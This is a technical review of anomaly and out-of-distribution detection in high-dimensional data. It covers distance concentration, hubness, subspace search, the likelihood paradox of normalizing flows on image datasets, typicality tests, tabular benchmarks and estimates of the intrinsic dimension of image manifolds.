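Real measurements often move together because they share causes. For example, the temperature, pressure and vibration of a pump all depend on how hard it is working. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán studied how such dependence affects the concentration of distances. They first proved the converse of Beyer and colleagues' theorem: if the nearest and farthest distances become equal, the relative variance of the distances must tend to 0. (The sample has to be large enough for the average of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values.) So if the relative variance stays above 0, distances keep some contrast in any number of dimensions.

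They then applied this to a standard model of correlated data, in which a few hidden factors drive all the measurements. With one factor y, measurement i is

x_i = a_i y + noise,

where a_i is the strength of the factor's effect on that measurement. The relative variance of the squared distance from the origin tends to

Var(y²) / (E[y²] + N)²,

where N is the total variance of the noise divided by the sum of the a_i². Suppose that y and the noise are both standard Gaussian and that a_i is 1 for relevant measurements and 0 for irrelevant ones. If all measurements are relevant, N is 1 and the limit is 0.5. If one in ten is relevant, N is 10 and the limit is 0.017. If the number of relevant measurements stays fixed while irrelevant ones accumulate, N grows without bound and the distances concentrate. Durrant and Kabán also show that a large number of hidden factors does not necessarily cause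 concentration, as long as the measurements remain richly correlated.

Durrant and Kabán compared several real datasets. In one, which measured 9,857 genes in 25 tumour samples, at least half of the other samples were within 1.3 times the distance to the nearest neighbour, for every sample. Distances between text documents were much more spread out, even though the documents had between 4,563 and 13,649 dimensions, one per word. Durrant and Kabán suggest that this is because most genes are irrelevant to any given disease, while few words are irrelevant to a text. Sample size may also explain part of the difference, since one of the text collections had 1,740 documents, and a larger collection is more likely to contain a close neighbour by chance.

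He, Kumar and Chang (2012), in *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, provide a way to estimate the influence of sample size. Their measure, relative contrast, is the average distance from a query to a random data point divided by the average distance to its nearest one. A value of 1 means no contrast at all. For n data points and independent dimensions, it is approximately

C = [1 + s Φ⁻¹(1/n)]^(−1/p)

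when s is small. Here s is the standard deviation of D^p divided by its average, p is 2 for ordinary distance, and Φ⁻¹(1/n) is the position on a standard bell curve below which a share 1/n of the values fall. For 100,000 points from a standard Gaussian, the formula gives a contrast of about 1.6 at d = 100, 1.11 at d = 1,000 and 1.06 at d = 3,072. At d = 1,000, using 10,000 times as many points raises it only from 1.11 to 1.17, so collecting more data is a very slow cure.

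He et al. also measured the contrast in four collections of image data with 95,000 items each. A collection with 384 dimensions had a contrast of 1.78, while one with 1,382 dimensions, most of them zero for any given image, had a contrast of 4.81. A third had 10,000 dimensions and a contrast of 1.66. The number of dimensions explains little of this variation. The number of directions needed to capture 85% of the variance explains more, since it was 71 for the first and third collections and 22 for the second. This agrees with von Brünken and Zimek, who attribute concentration more to intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary around a point, than to the number of measurements.

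But contrast among normal points does not guarantee that anomalies are detectable, and it can even hide them. In the one-factor model with 1,000 relevant measurements, distances keep their contrast because R² varies widely with y. Its standard deviation is about 1,400, compared with 45 for independent readings, so a fault that adds 36 to R² is far harder to see. An ellipse fitted to the correlations, as in the pump example, removes the variation caused by y. The fault then adds about 36 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is 45, so it is as hard to see as it was with independent readings. The converse theorem shows that distances do not always become meaningless, but it does not show that an anomaly masked by irrelevant readings can be detected.

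### Points that are near to everything

Detectors that use nearest neighbours also face a problem called hubness. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a dataset was among the five nearest neighbours of other points. This count always averages five. For 10,000 Gaussian points in three dimensions, the counts were spread almost symmetrically around the average, with a skewness of 0.12 (a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0). The skewness rose to 2.1 in 20 dimensions and 19.2 in 100. A few points, the hubs, had become neighbours of very many others, while many points, which the paper calls antihubs, were neighbours of few or none.

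The Gaussian shell explains how this happens. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre and on average 14.1 from the other points. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre is on average 13.1 from the others. The distances from either point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so the inner point's average is lower by roughly one standard deviation. This makes it more likely than the typical point to be a near neighbour of nearly every other point. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, the gap between two such averages keeps growing once the number of dimensions is large enough.

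Antihubs are on the outer side of the shell, far from other points, so a score such as the distance to the fifth nearest neighbour marks them as anomalous even though they are normal. In uniform data with no real outliers, the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores grew with the number of dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues therefore think the danger is that high dimension creates artificial outliers, not that concentration makes every point look like an equally good outlier. Both descriptions fit the shell, because the differences between distances can persist or grow while becoming small relative to the distances themselves.

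A threshold set on normal data can still hold the overall false alarm rate at 5%, but the false alarms will fall mostly on antihubs, and a real anomaly has to score higher than they do to be noticed. Hubs also distort LOF scores, which compare a point with its neighbours. If most of those neighbours are hubs in the more crowded inner part of the shell, a harmless outer point will look isolated. An anomaly closer to the centre than the normal data may get one of the lowest scores.

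In 50 real datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues then shuffled the values of each measurement across data points, which preserves each measurement's distribution but destroys the correlations between measurements. For one set of handwritten digits with 216 features, this raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. Correlations in real data therefore reduce hubness to some extent, and Zimek and colleagues point out that some high-dimensional datasets have no hubs.

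### Searching subsets of the measurements

Leaving out irrelevant measurements can expose an anomaly that they hide, but which measurements are irrelevant depends on the anomaly. Subspace methods therefore test many small subsets of the measurements to see whether a point is unusual in any of them. If the pump's temperature and pressure sensors were two among 3,072, a search that reached this pair would test the point on those two measurements alone.

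With d measurements there are 2^d subsets, so checking them all becomes impossible as d grows. Methods that search for clusters in subsets can save work by starting with single measurements and extending only those that look promising. Zimek and colleagues report that no useful measure of outlyingness allows this shortcut. In the pump example, neither sensor looks suspicious on its own, so a search that starts with single sensors would not go on to combine them.

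Checking many subsets also causes false alarms, as the box did. With 100 sensors, there are 4,950 pairs. If each pair has its own ellipse that holds 99% of normal readings, a normal observation will fall outside about 50 ellipses on average. With enough subsets, any point will look like an outlier in at least one, a problem Zimek and colleagues call data snooping.

Larger ellipses correct for this. With 4,950 pairs, raising the limit on the squared distance from 9.2 to 23 keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5%. For the 4.7 million pairs among 3,072 sensors, the limit becomes 37. The pump's fault had a squared distance of 45, which exceeds both limits, so a search restricted to pairs can work for a strong anomaly. If the search covers subsets of every size from 100 sensors and divides the 5% equally among them, the limit for a pair rises to about 145 and the search misses the fault.

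Many methods reduce the number of subsets by choosing them in advance. HiCS, which Zimek and colleagues review, selects subsets whose measurements depend strongly on each other and then calculates LOF scores within them. Because it selects the subsets without using the point under test, it limits data snooping. It would probably pick the pump's temperature and pressure, but it could miss a pair of measurements that are normally unrelated and become informative only during a fault. SOD finds a point's neighbours first and then searches for measurements on which those neighbours have similar values. This can become circular, since finding the right neighbours may require knowing which measurements matter.

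Distances from different subsets of measurements also need rescaling for the number of dimensions before they can be compared. Adding a measurement never reduces an ordinary distance, so the full set always gives the largest distance, even if some of its measurements are irrelevant. Density also depends on the number of measurements. An early method by Aggarwal and Yu (2001) divides each measurement into ranges and looks for combinations of ranges that contain unexpectedly few points. With 10,000 points and 10 ranges per measurement, a combination of ranges from four measurements should contain one point on average, so finding an empty one is not surprising.

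The corrected limits also depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the data. With 4.7 million pairs, each ellipse must exclude no more than about one normal reading in 100 million. Few machines will produce enough readings to check such a limit directly, so the limit of 37 comes from the formula for the bell curve. If extreme readings are even slightly more common than that formula predicts, the false alarms return.

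## Are normal data found where the density is highest?

A detector can also ignore distance and flag any input whose density is too low. This rule follows from defining the normal region as a density level set. Such a region always contains the point of highest density, but in high dimensions normal data may never come near that point. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, but in high dimensions its samples lie in a thin shell around the centre, with almost none near it.

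Its density falls with the distance r from the centre in proportion to e^(−r²/2). The room available at that distance grows in proportion to r^(d−1). The share of samples near distance r depends on the product,

r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2),

which is largest at r = √(d − 1). In 100 dimensions, the density at distance 10 is about 2 × 10^16 times lower than at distance 5. But there is 6 × 10^29 times as much room, so samples are about 3 × 10^13 times more common at distance 10. In 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density on the shell.

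Information theorists have a name for the place where samples do fall, the typical set. It contains the points whose log-density is close to its average:

A = {x : |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε}.

Here H is the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and ε determines the width of the typical set. For the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes |R² − d| ≤ 2ε, where R is the distance from the centre. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 77, the typical set is the shell between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre, which holds about 95% of samples.

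The ball of radius 56.8 holds slightly more samples than this shell, and the shell's hole is only about one part in 10^67 of the ball's volume. If anomalies were spread evenly through space, the hole would make no practical difference. It matters only if anomalies gather where the density is unusually high, which seemed unlikely until researchers tried density models on photographs.

### House numbers and photographs

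In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed protecting a neural network by modelling the density of its training inputs and rejecting new inputs with low density. By 2018, deep generative models, which learn a distribution from examples and can draw new samples from it, seemed good enough to do this for images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, and then giving it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

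Likelihood is the density that a model gives to an input. The figures here are in bits per dimension, calculated by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood and dividing it by the number of dimensions, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house-number images averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the likelihood of a typical house-number image about 10^994 times higher.

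The same thing happened with models trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and tested on handwritten digits. It also happened with models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet and tested on house numbers, and with two other kinds of generative model. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as expected. Although the CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, its samples never looked like house numbers.

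Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) later tested a likelihood threshold on this pair of datasets in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The AUROC was 0.055 with Glow and 0.060 with RealNVP, a similar model. This means that when one image was drawn at random from each dataset, the house number had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time. Reversing the rule to flag high likelihoods would detect the house numbers but miss random noise, which has a very low likelihood.

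### How a normalizing flow computes likelihood

Glow and RealNVP are normalizing flows. A flow is a function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. Training adjusts f so that the z values of normal images resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

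where p_Z is the density of the Gaussian. The second term measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles the length of a tiny interval, the probability that covers two units after the transformation came from one unit before it, so the density before it was twice as high.

For a general function, the determinant would take too long to compute. Flows such as RealNVP therefore consist of many simple steps called coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the numbers unchanged and feeds them to a small neural network, which outputs a shift t and a scale s for each of the other numbers. The layer adds t to each of these other numbers and multiplies the result by e^s. Each layer is easy to run backwards because the unchanged numbers give the same t and s, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the s values.

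The flow is trained to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training images, with no information about what an anomaly looks like. This relies on total probability being 1, so raising the density in one place has to lower it somewhere else.

When Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two terms separately, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, and the stretching term was much higher. They then trained a flow that stretches space equally everywhere, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Only the Gaussian term can differ between images in such a flow, so it must have mapped the house numbers closer to the centre of the Gaussian than the CIFAR-10 images.

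### The typicality test

This suggests an explanation that blames the threshold rule and not the model. House numbers might be like the centre of the Gaussian, in a region of high density and so little volume that samples never fall there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this and built a test on it, which flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. The test has four steps:

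1. Train a generative model and average −log p(x) over the training images. This estimates the entropy H.
2. From normal images kept out of training, draw many batches of M images, with replacement. Average −log p(x) over each batch and record how far the average is from H.
3. Set the limit so that 99% of these batches are within it.
4. Average −log p(x) over a new batch of M images, and flag the whole batch if the average is further from H than the limit.

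With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on images of clothes, it flagged 14% of batches of two digit images and 100% of batches of ten.

The test needs batches because the likelihoods of single images vary a lot. Averaging over M images divides this variation by √M but doesn't change the average difference between normal and anomalous images. Suppose the log-likelihoods of normal and anomalous images follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the test then detects 14% of single anomalies, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

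This is little help to someone who has to decide whether to trust a network's answer on a single image. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that in most applications, inputs don't arrive in batches that are all normal or all anomalous. A batch with one anomaly and nine normal images would have an almost ordinary average.

Larger batches do not help when the likelihoods already match. A PixelCNN is a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. When one was trained on pictures of clothes and given pictures of letters (NotMNIST), the test flagged 1% of batches at every size up to 25. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had likelihoods so close to those of the faces that Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that no limit could reliably separate them. The simple Gaussian has the same weakness. If one of 3,072 readings shifts by 6 standard deviations, a typical set that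 holds 95% of normal points detects the fault about 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the ball.

### Could a perfect model make the same mistake?

The typicality explanation implies that even the true density could be higher for house numbers than for photographs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain when this would happen. They write the average log-likelihood that a model gives to data from any distribution Q as

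−KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits Q and is zero when the two are identical. The second is the entropy of Q, which does not depend on the model. If the anomalies have much lower entropy than the normal data, which roughly means they vary less, they can have a higher average likelihood even though the model fits them worse. For a perfect model, this happens when the difference in entropy exceeds the anomalies' divergence from the model.

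Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian, and anomalies have the same centre but half the standard deviation in every reading. With the exact density as the score, the AUROC is 0.30 for one reading, 0.20 for two and 0.02 for ten, so anomalies usually have a higher density than normal data. This becomes more consistent as the number of dimensions d increases, because the average difference in log-likelihood grows in proportion to d and the random variation only in proportion to √d.

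In many dimensions, a typicality test would detect these anomalies because they lie far inside the shell. But if every anomalous reading also shifts by 0.87, the average of R² is the same as for normal data. A typicality test then misses the anomalies however large the batch, although averaging the 3,072 readings of a single anomaly would reveal it, since the result would be about 0.87 instead of close to 0. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem warn of such cases, in which fit and entropy both differ but the likelihoods happen to match.

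They propose comparing the model with a second, more general one. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood cancels H(Q), so the average score depends only on how well each model fits the input. They report no experiments, partly because estimating entropy in high dimensions is hard. They also concede that an imperfect model may be part of the problem. If normal data could never include a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, whatever their entropy.

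### Simple images and predictable pixels

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) had already found a pattern that fits the entropy explanation. They took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from twelve collections. The model assigned the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, followed by drawings and digits on plain backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise.

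To vary complexity alone, they took noise images and averaged the pixels in ever larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They also compressed images with formats such as PNG, which produce smaller files for simpler images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so file size alone would detect anomalies about as well as the model.

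They therefore subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Both terms are now in bits per dimension, and a higher S means a more anomalous image. S compares two models, with the compressor as the general one. With Glow, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs from other classes. But Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with training images, and new CIFAR-10 images compared in the same way had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the expected 0.5. Part of the 0.736 therefore comes from a difference between training images and new ones.

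Kirichenko and colleagues explain why simple images have high likelihoods in a flow. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also pushes z away from the centre of the Gaussian, unless the shift t has first brought the number being scaled close to zero. A coupling layer therefore gives a high likelihood when its small network can predict the numbers the layer changes from those it leaves unchanged. The two sets usually alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the network can predict each changed pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels are similar in nearly all images, so a flow trained on clothes can predict the pixels of a digit just as well. Prediction is easiest in large patches of one colour, which are common in simple images.

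They found a second mechanism by making each layer predict one half of the image from the other half. A flow trained on images of clothes, and never on digits, could still reproduce half of a digit accurately. It could do this only because an earlier layer had encoded information about that half in the other half, and a later layer had decoded it.

Both mechanisms suggest ways to change the outcome. When Kirichenko and colleagues forced the small networks to pass information through a narrow layer, the flow trained on clothes gave digits a lower likelihood than clothes. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

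Replacing pixels with more meaningful features helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features per image, taken from a network trained to classify ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.73 for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and over 0.99 for telling faces from house numbers. On pixels, it was about 0.06 for both pairs. Since 1,792 is more than half of the 3,072 pixel values in each image, they argue that high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

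### Is the model simply wrong?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that images of house numbers probably have zero density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, and that deep generative models estimate this density wrongly. They reason that even infinitely many samples from the source of CIFAR-10 would not include a house number, but accept that nobody can test this assumption.

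A model can be wrong in this way and still seem accurate. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally likely, and 100 anomalies with a true probability of zero. If a model wrongly moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to the anomalies, each anomaly has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each normal image. Only one sample in 10,000 would be an anomaly, and the average log-likelihood of normal images would fall by only about 0.0001. The mistake would not show up in samples or in the likelihood of new normal images. This could explain why the CIFAR-10 models never produced house numbers, especially if there are far fewer possible smooth images than textured ones.

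Zhang and colleagues also criticise typicality itself, using an example similar to tossing a weighted coin that lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads. It is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 heads, but it isn't in the typical set. Replacing one 75-head sequence in that set with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly raise its total probability. They argue that the normal data alone give no reason to prefer the typical set. This is right, but anomalies may still gather at unusually high likelihoods, which would be a practical reason to exclude points with such likelihoods from the normal region.

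They also object that if the distribution of normal data could produce house numbers, no detector could be perfect, and a wrong model could do better than the right one. They demonstrated the second point by treating one trained Glow model as the true distribution and training another on samples from it. With celebrity faces as the anomalies, the imperfect copy had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. These consequences are awkward but not absurd. The overlap between photographs and house numbers could be too small to matter in practice.

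The success of typicality tests doesn't show which explanation is right either. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend the idea of typicality to other statistics of a model and flag inputs whose values are rare among the training data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, propose another typicality-based test and think that likelihood can fail even when the model is well calibrated. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, flagging very high likelihoods will also detect anomalies when a model wrongly gives them very high likelihoods.

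Such errors occur in experiments where the true density is known. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, generated data from 20 separate Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and fitted models of the same form. In five attempts, the fitted models used only about 12 of their 20 clusters, so some of those clusters stretched across the empty space between real ones. Nearly all real samples were in the typical set of each fitted model, but only about 40% of the models' own samples were in the true typical set. A typicality test based on such a model would accept many points that the true distribution almost never produces.

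The training objective encourages this because it penalises a model heavily for giving real data a very low density, but only indirectly for giving density to empty space. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the fitted bell curve peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. A single Gaussian fitted to the pump's idling and full-power readings would have the same fault.

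For images, the best evidence of model error is that different models give conflicting results. Nalisnick and colleagues trained three models on the same pictures of clothes, and the typicality test flagged 99% of pairs of letters with one model, 8% with another and 1% with the third. At most one of the three can be close to the true density of those letters. So model error explains at least part of the paradox, and Kirichenko and colleagues show how it can arise in flows. It is still unknown whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, because nobody knows the true density.

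### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

If low entropy gives anomalies a high likelihood, adding random noise to them should lower that likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026) first tested this in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* by adding noise only to the anomalies, which were images of house numbers. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, fairly weak noise raised the AUROC almost to 1. In practice, however, a detector can't add noise only to the anomalies, because it hasn't yet identified them.

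Their method, SPEM, uses a second network, a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet, to set the amount of noise added to each image. It stores the network's features for all normal training images and finds the greatest similarity λ between a new image's features and any of those stored. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ), so less familiar images get more noise, and scores the noisy image by its likelihood in the flow. The flow needs no further training.

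The table gives AUROCs for single images on five of their ten pairs of collections, using ResFlow, a type of flow. "Typicality" is how far one image's log-likelihood is from the average, and "complexity" is the correction based on compressed size.

| Normal / anomalous | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity | SPEM | Similarity λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
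| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Clothes / digits | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.881 | 0.921 | 0.945 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits / clothes | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

SPEM scored at least 0.92 on all ten pairs. Typicality and complexity each fixed the best-known failure but did badly on another pair. Likelihood scored a surprisingly high 0.880 for clothes against digits, where Kirichenko and colleagues measured 0.13 with Glow and 0.11 with RealNVP. Kim and Yoon used a different flow, enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels. The reversal disappeared with these changes, which is further evidence that the paradox depends heavily on the model and the data format.

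The last column shows that SPEM gets its accuracy from similarity, which alone did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs, without any flow. Kim and Yoon also replaced the image with pure noise of the chosen strength, and this worked about as well as SPEM. In that version, the only information the flow receives about the image is the noise strength set by the other network.

To see whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that separated normal images from anomalies with an AUROC of only 0.76. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, SPEM raised this to 0.82. But the likelihood of the untouched images had an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the noise destroyed most of the information in the flow's likelihood. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM is better than similarity alone, and present it mainly as a test of the entropy explanation. As a detector, it relies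 on a network that has learned from ImageNet what objects look like, and a density estimated from the normal images alone doesn't provide that information.

### Tables of measurements

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two sets of physics measurements, with 15 and 50 dimensions, and found AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 with no reversal. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) extended the tests to all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench benchmark. For each dataset, Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow on half of the normal data and flagged points with low likelihood.

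This plain threshold had an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 detectors. The next best, a recent deep learning method called DRL, had 0.836, and the local outlier factor had 0.817. The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%. It also did better than the typicality test. For each method, Kim and colleagues chose the settings with the best average on these same datasets, so all the averages are probably somewhat too high.

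They also define a counterintuitive failure of likelihood as a case where more than a share β of the other detectors beat the flow and each of those detectors leads it by more than γ. They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no dataset met the definition.

The second condition compares the flow with other detectors to separate a fault of the flow from a dataset that is hard for every detector, but one other weak detector can keep a failure from counting. If the flow has an AUROC of 0.06, twelve detectors have 0.90 and a thirteenth has 0.07, the smallest lead over the flow is 0.01, so this obvious failure would not count. Kim and colleagues found that using the average or largest lead instead changes nothing. However, no detector led the flow by more than 0.166 on any tabular dataset, so with γ at 0.3 or more, none of these datasets could have counted as a failure.

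The flow's AUROC was below 0.6 on five of the 47 datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast. On yeast it was 0.465, and eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5. Under the definition, this result is due to the dataset being hard, even though its anomalies had higher likelihoods than normal points more often than not.

The first of two reasons Kim and colleagues give for the difference from images is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. They prove that if the normal data's entropy exceeds the anomalies' by more than the divergence between the two, a lower bound on the average likelihood gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions. The gap itself doesn't have to fall with the bound, but under a stricter condition on every dimension it is certain to be negative.

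They tested this by reducing images to fewer numbers. Going from 1,024 numbers to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.08 to 0.35 for CIFAR-100 against house numbers, and from 0.12 to 0.47 for faces against house numbers. Both are still below 0.5 at a size common among the tables, so low dimension can weaken the reversal but does not remove it. With the normal and anomalous collections swapped, fewer dimensions made detection worse. The theorem also applies only when anomalies have the lower entropy. Anomalies in tables may often be more scattered than normal data, which would prevent a reversal in any number of dimensions.

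The second reason is that columns in a table are usually less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. To support this, Kim and colleagues estimate that intrinsic dimension is at most 2% of the number of pixels in four image collections, but around 40 to 80% of the number of columns in four of the tables. A flow trained on a table therefore has fewer general-purpose correlations to use, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation.

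They also trained flows on ten collections of image and text embeddings, which are lists of features from pretrained networks. The flow beat the six other deep learning methods on nine of the ten. Its AUROC was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 features and 0.91 on pictures of industrial defects, but 0.58 on house numbers and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. These tasks differ from separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.501, which is no better than guessing. This doesn't count as a failure under their definition either, because the best of the other methods reached only 0.54.

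## Can the region follow the thin surface on which data lie?

Random pixel values almost never form a picture, so photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis is the stronger claim that high-dimensional data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. (A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does.) *Clustered Hierarchical Anomaly and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (Ishaq, Howard and Daniels, 2021) compares such a surface to a crumpled sheet of paper, which is two-dimensional but takes up a ball-shaped space. Any box, ball or ellipse around the paper also includes the gaps between its folds, and so includes points that are not on the paper. A region that followed the sheet would leave those points out.

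### How many dimensions do images have?

One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension of such a surface, the number of directions in which one can move on it, is to count neighbours. If data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling r takes in 4 times as many points on a sheet and 8 times as many in a solid. A standard estimator applies this to the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

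d = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Nearly equal distances from a point to its nearest neighbours give a high dimension estimate. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) averaged such estimates over many images, using between 3 and 20 neighbours for each. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each. To check the method, they took an image generator with 128 adjustable inputs and fixed all but 10 of them. The estimates for the resulting pictures were close to 10.

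However, checking an estimator at 10 dimensions gives little assurance that it is accurate at 100. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimators of this kind underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Such a model learns the direction in which a noisy image's probability rises fastest. Near the surface, that direction points straight back to it. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses this to estimate the surface's intrinsic dimension. The method adds a little noise to one image many times, collects these directions and counts how many are independent. These directions lead off the surface, so subtracting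 their number from the total number of dimensions gives the intrinsic dimension. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions placed in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51.

On real images, the diffusion-based method gives far higher estimates of dimension than neighbour counting. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) used another diffusion-based method and found averages of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothes. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on 6,742 images of the digit 1, and the estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7. It also tested methods on photographs of a sculpted face that differed only in camera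 position (two numbers) and lighting (one number), and those estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7.

Estimates of the dimension may disagree partly because it depends on the scale at which the data are examined. As *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) explains, a noisy curve in three-dimensional space looks one-dimensional from a distance, but from close up the noise spreads it in two and then three directions. An estimate for images therefore depends on how much fine detail counts as real variation.

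### One smooth surface or several pieces?

If all images of digits lay on one connected surface, you could gradually turn any digit into any other without passing through an image that isn't a digit. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one per class. They tested this with generators that transform random noise continuously into images. Such a generator can't cover two separate surfaces without also producing images in between, so if the classes are separate, one small generator per class should do better than a single generator for all of them.

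Training a separate generator for each class improved the images on most collections, with the same total computing. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the score improved from 19.1 to 13.5 for MNIST and from 51.2 to 36.8 for clothes. Splitting the images into random groups made both scores worse, so the gain didn't come from having more generators. For house numbers, however, random groups scored slightly better than classes, within a large margin of error. For CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. Dimension also seems to vary between classes. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates values from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2.

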